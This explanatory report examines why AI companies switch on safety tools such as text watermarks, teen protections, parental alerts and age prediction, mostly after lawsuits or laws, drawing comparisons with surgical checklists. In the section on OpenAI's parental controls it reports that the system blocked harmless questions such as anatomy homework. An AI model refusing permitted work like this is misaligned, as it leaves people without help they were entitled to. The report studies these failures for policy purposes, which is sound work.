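Watermarks are harder to test because their effect depends on how people react when they know about them. The EU launch can't show whether OpenAI's users would leave for a rival without a watermark, since the law applies to rivals too. Claude's use outside the EU is better evidence, because ChatGPT's text there has no watermark by default. But Anthropic introduced the watermark with new models, so a gain in users who wanted the better model could hide any loss of users who disliked the watermark.

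A company could get a clearer answer by randomly dividing similar countries outside the EU into three groups. It would leave text unmarked in the first, announce a watermark with a restricted detector in the second, and announce a watermark with a public detector in the third. If use fell only in the third group, users would be objecting to the public detector rather than the watermark. If use stayed the same in all three, the 2023 survey would have been a poor guide to what people do, and fear of losing customers would no longer be a good reason to leave the watermark off.

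## Whether lawsuits, laws and accidents get tools switched on

OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2023 but did not mark ChatGPT's text until European law required it in 2026. Organizations have acted faster after accidents and breaches. The FAA restored the altitude warnings at Guam 17 days after the crash, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and tests within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

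If a company launches a tool soon after a lawsuit or an accident, technical problems were probably not the only reason for the delay. But the company may have already planned to release the tool then, or may have rushed it out before it worked. Knowing whether work started before the lawsuit or accident, and how well the first version performed, helps distinguish these explanations.

### Lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots

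The clearest sequence involves OpenAI and Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters.

| Date | Outside pressure | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI | It announced limits on sexual conversations with minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued Character.AI | It announced safety features for teenagers within days |
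| August 2025 | The Raine family sued OpenAI | It launched parental controls about five weeks later and age prediction about five months later |
| By October 2025 | Regulators were questioning Character.AI about children, and more families had sued | It announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18 |

The speed of the first two responses suggests that Character.AI had done some of the work beforehand. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports the same-day change, and a new safeguard usually takes more than a day to build and test. The company may have known the lawsuit was coming, so the work could still have been a response to it.

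A week after the Raine suit, OpenAI wrote that it had begun building features for families earlier that year. By September 29, parental controls were available to all ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Parents could link their account with a teenager's, turn features off and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. As a defendant, OpenAI had a reason to claim an early start, but the claim is plausible because five weeks would have been a short time to build all this from nothing. The lawsuit may therefore have brought the launch forward rather than prompted the project.

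Age prediction was a harder choice. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI admitting that the plan was "a privacy compromise for adults", some of whom would have to show identification. That drawback was the same before and after the lawsuits, so legal pressure probably changed how much weight OpenAI gave it.

Character.AI said it ended open-ended chats because of questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). The company's stated reason is better evidence of what prompted the change than timing alone, although a company facing several lawsuits may prefer to credit regulators.

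A 14-year-old could avoid Character.AI's earlier protections for minors by typing a false birth date. In October 2025, a year after the first suit, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal questions to Character.AI and three other companion services. It found that none of the four had meaningful age checks and that they relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up.

### How well the first versions worked

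OpenAI's parental controls worked unevenly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had adults pose as children and try prompts in seven areas on an account linked to a parent's inbox. Prompts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never produced an alert, while conversations about physical harm, pornography and health produced alerts only some of the time. The system also blocked harmless questions, such as homework about anatomy.

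The lack of alerts in four areas is weak grounds for criticism, because OpenAI had promised alerts about acute distress, not about malware. The inconsistent alerts about physical harm matter more. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI's policy, its thresholds or late email caused the missing alerts.

Age prediction estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of its signals, including the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage protections, and an adult can remove them by sending a selfie to an outside company. The announcement gives no error rates.

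The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites the best available figure, from Wall Street Journal reporting that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people.

Mistaking adults for teenagers matters too. Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million adult users and the system wrongly treats 5% of them as teenagers. The restricted version would then hold 35 million adults alongside 88 million minors, so more than one in four of its users would be there by mistake. The 5% is invented, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* confirms that some adults did get stuck in the restricted version.

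Whether a tool is ready depends partly on what it is used for. OpenAI used the detector to protect teenagers while still struggling to make it accurate enough for a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats. The company postponed that mode's launch in March 2026, partly because of technical problems. A detector that catches 88% of minors can protect most of them, but it would still have let millions into the erotic chats.

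In August 2026, OpenAI combined these protections in a new version of the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically covers users who give their age as 13 to 17 and anyone else the system estimates to be under 18. Fowler (2026) reports the results of tests by the campaign group Common Sense Media in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

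Over a week, testers using adult accounts sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts containing signs that the writer was a teenager, such as mentions of puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. The model did use the stated age in one reply, which described how much people differ "at 13".

The system classifies accounts, so a thousand prompts amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Still, if it missed only 12% of minors' accounts, the chance of it missing both of two accounts would be about 1.4%. The result may be due to the accounts being new, since accounts with a week of activity are probably much harder to classify than older ones. But a child who signs up with a false age also has a new account.

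The testers also held conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some an hour long, on fresh accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. They received four alerts in their wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. When clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, 33% of replies named a hotline before the launch and 23% did after it. Changes to the underlying model could have caused the drop, so the new version wasn't necessarily at fault.

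OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler replies that activation can take several hours but that alerts failed well after that. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media gets funding from OpenAI, which makes it unlikely to exaggerate the company's failures.

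Even a reliable alert can't reach a parent who hasn't linked an account. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it is unknown how many families have linked accounts. On Instagram, very few young users had parental supervision turned on.

Other companies had similar gaps. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in the winter of 2025–26, using 1,050 experiments with prompts typical of children under 13. The chatbots' age estimates were 93% to 99% accurate when the prompts gave an age or school grade. With indirect clues, such as a favorite cartoon, accuracy was 19% at first and rose to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the five blocked the supposed child, though their policies generally barred children that young.

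The low accuracy on indirect clues supports engineers who say that guessing ages is hard, but a company can act on a statement like "I am 9 years old" with existing technology. Because an adult may be joking or quoting a child, the chatbot could respond by asking for proof of age.

### What the law required by December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these tools directly.

| Law | Main requirement | Start | Possible cost of a violation |
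|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2 for older ones | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 942 | Hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video, and a free public detector | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 for each day of each violation |
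| California's SB 243 | A published procedure for companion chatbots to handle suicidal users, and extra protections for known minors | January 1, 2026 | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both marking laws started late. California moved its start date from January to August 2026. In Europe, all generative systems were due to comply on August 2, but the Commission proposed giving older ones until February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Lawmakers shortened that extension to December 2, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The change appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

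Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. Fines could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amended law also gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), says that Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body to be fully set up, opened on October 28, and that officials are still writing common technical standards for the marks. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless started marking text before they could be fined for leaving older systems unmarked, so the prospect of enforcement was apparently enough to make them act.

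California's marking law requires a public detector but does not cover text. Europe's marking law covers text, but OpenAI still hasn't opened its text detector to the public, so a teacher in Paris or Los Angeles can't use it to check an essay.

SB 243's requirements for chatbot operators are narrow. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A company could raise that number by showing a helpline to nearly everyone, so it is a poor measure of how many people in danger the chatbot missed.

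Older mandates provide some evidence that a legal duty gets safety tools switched on. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, from the UK communications regulator, finds that the country's ten most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 now check ages. Age-checking services had existed for years, so the lack of a tool can't have been the main obstacle. Ofcom also reports that few children seem to get around the checks, but children may not admit to it.

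Pressure on companies doesn't always produce a better safeguard. After eSafety questioned them, Character.AI added age checks in Australia, Chai began requiring a paid subscription for chats, Nomi promised further checks, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. Australia can fine a company up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply with its codes, which may be a good reason for a small company to leave. Chub AI's withdrawal may make children in Australia safer, but it does nothing for users elsewhere.

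### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked seven companies how their chatbots affected children. It went further in 2026. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking records of safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

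Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states.

These cases are too recent to show what they will change. Because they concern what OpenAI promised, they give companies a reason to make advertised safeguards work, or to advertise less. In July 2026, after months of criticism over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, but it did not name the shooting as the reason.

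### When a detector becomes evidence

Liability can also discourage a company from running a detector, because the detector creates a record of what the company knew. The Raine family's lawsuit relies on OpenAI's moderation scores, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely on OpenAI having flagged the account. Both cases would be harder to argue if OpenAI had never run a detector.

Suppose 100 users a year are seriously harmed, and the company has a 5% chance of paying $10 million in each case. It would expect to pay $50 million a year. A detector would prevent 40 of the cases, but the record it creates would raise the chance of paying in each of the other 60 to 10%. The company would then expect to pay $60 million a year, $10 million more than before, even though 40 fewer people would be harmed.

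The detector lowers the bill only if:

share of harm prevented > 1 − (chance of paying without a record ÷ chance of paying with one)

In this example, the detector would have to prevent more than half the cases. The result changes if courts treat companies that avoid looking just as harshly. Without the detector, the company would then pay in 10 of the 100 cases, for a total of $100 million, and running the detector would save it $40 million.

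The US federal children's privacy law, COPPA, applies to services aimed at children and to others with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A company with a general-purpose chatbot can therefore reduce its duties by not finding out how old its users are. Some state laws also cover companies that "willfully disregard" a user's age. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) lists ways to show that Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI can tell which users are minors, including the fact that a platform restricts features for them. Under a rule based only on knowledge, such a safeguard would count against the company that built it.

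The legal risk of screening content predates AI. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court found that an online service was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated another service as a publisher, partly because it screened users' posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services that moderate. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a company from claims about text its own chatbot generated.

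Legal scholars have described the same incentive in other industries. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that chemical companies can gain by not testing their products, because injured people have to prove what caused the harm and would have used those tests as evidence.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former Meta employees had accused the company's lawyers of discouraging research that might show young children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta denied suppressing research.

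Other evidence suggests that legal exposure alone seldom determines whether companies use their safety tools. US law requires online services to report child abuse images they find but does not require them to search. Under this same law, Facebook made nearly 18 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2023, while Apple made 267. OpenAI also added age prediction and more alerts after families had used its records against it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

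No public document shows an AI company leaving a working classifier off because of the record it would create. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, since advice to leave one off would come from lawyers and usually stay confidential. Companies do have an incentive to avoid creating such records, but there is too little evidence to treat it as a common reason they fail to deploy safety tools.

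Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of documenting safety problems without eliminating liability. A 2005 US law lets hospitals share reports of medical errors with patient-safety organizations and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits. Injured patients can still obtain the hospital's ordinary medical records.

### Surgical checklists, before and after a mandate

Surgery is a better test of mandates than chatbots are, because hospitals count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items that a surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity before the anesthetic and counts the sponges before the patient leaves the room.

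In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared about 3,700 patients before with about 4,000 after. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after.

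| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study and by about 8% in Ontario. The Ontario change could have been chance, but the checklist may still have helped, since the margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured difference was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

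The checklist may not account for all of the large gains in 2009. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part, their teams knew researchers were watching, and the study did not compare them with similar hospitals that weren't using the checklist. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it.

A stronger study suggests that the checklist can work. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths did not fall significantly overall.

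Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, offered a simpler explanation for the Ontario results in an editorial published with the study. He thought staff probably had not really used the checklist. The hospitals had reported using it in nearly all operations, but Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) showed in *Implementing a surgical checklist* that such reports can be unreliable. They watched 142 operations at a Texas children's hospital that recorded 100% compliance with the part of the checklist done before the first incision. The teams completed an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team completed all of them.

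### Formal rules and actual practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described this pattern decades earlier in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), where they argued that organizations adopt many formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them. A hospital or school with the expected structure looks competent and gets money and support more easily, whether or not the structure improves its work.

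Formal rules can also get in the way of an organization's daily work. The organization can avoid this conflict by keeping the formal rule but letting staff work as they did before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It avoids inspections that would reveal the difference, and managers and outsiders assume in good faith that staff are following the rule. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a nurse may tick a box on a checklist because the team did discuss the patient, even if it skipped most of the items.

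The theory predicts that a mandate will change paperwork more than practice if outsiders check only that a safeguard exists. The Texas observations fit this well, but Ontario's results fit it less clearly because hospitals there might have used the checklist properly and still gained little from it. Any gap between paperwork and practice may be temporary, since staff who care about the rule can use it to demand time and training.

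Chatbot companies could comply with the new laws in the same way. A published procedure for responding to suicidal users doesn't show how often the chatbot follows it, and a parental alert listed among a product's features may not arrive. OpenAI's gaps don't prove decoupling, however, because a sincere effort to build a difficult tool can also produce a poor first version. The difference should become clear over time, because a company trying to make the tool work will measure and reduce its misses, while one that mainly needs to show it has a tool has little reason to count them.

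Regulators could make decoupling harder by testing the tools themselves, as the FAA did with its altitude warnings. An agency could open accounts that look like those of distressed teenagers, run them for several months, and publish the share that led to an alert. It would also need accounts of ordinary adults and teenagers to count false alarms, or companies could pass by alerting every parent.
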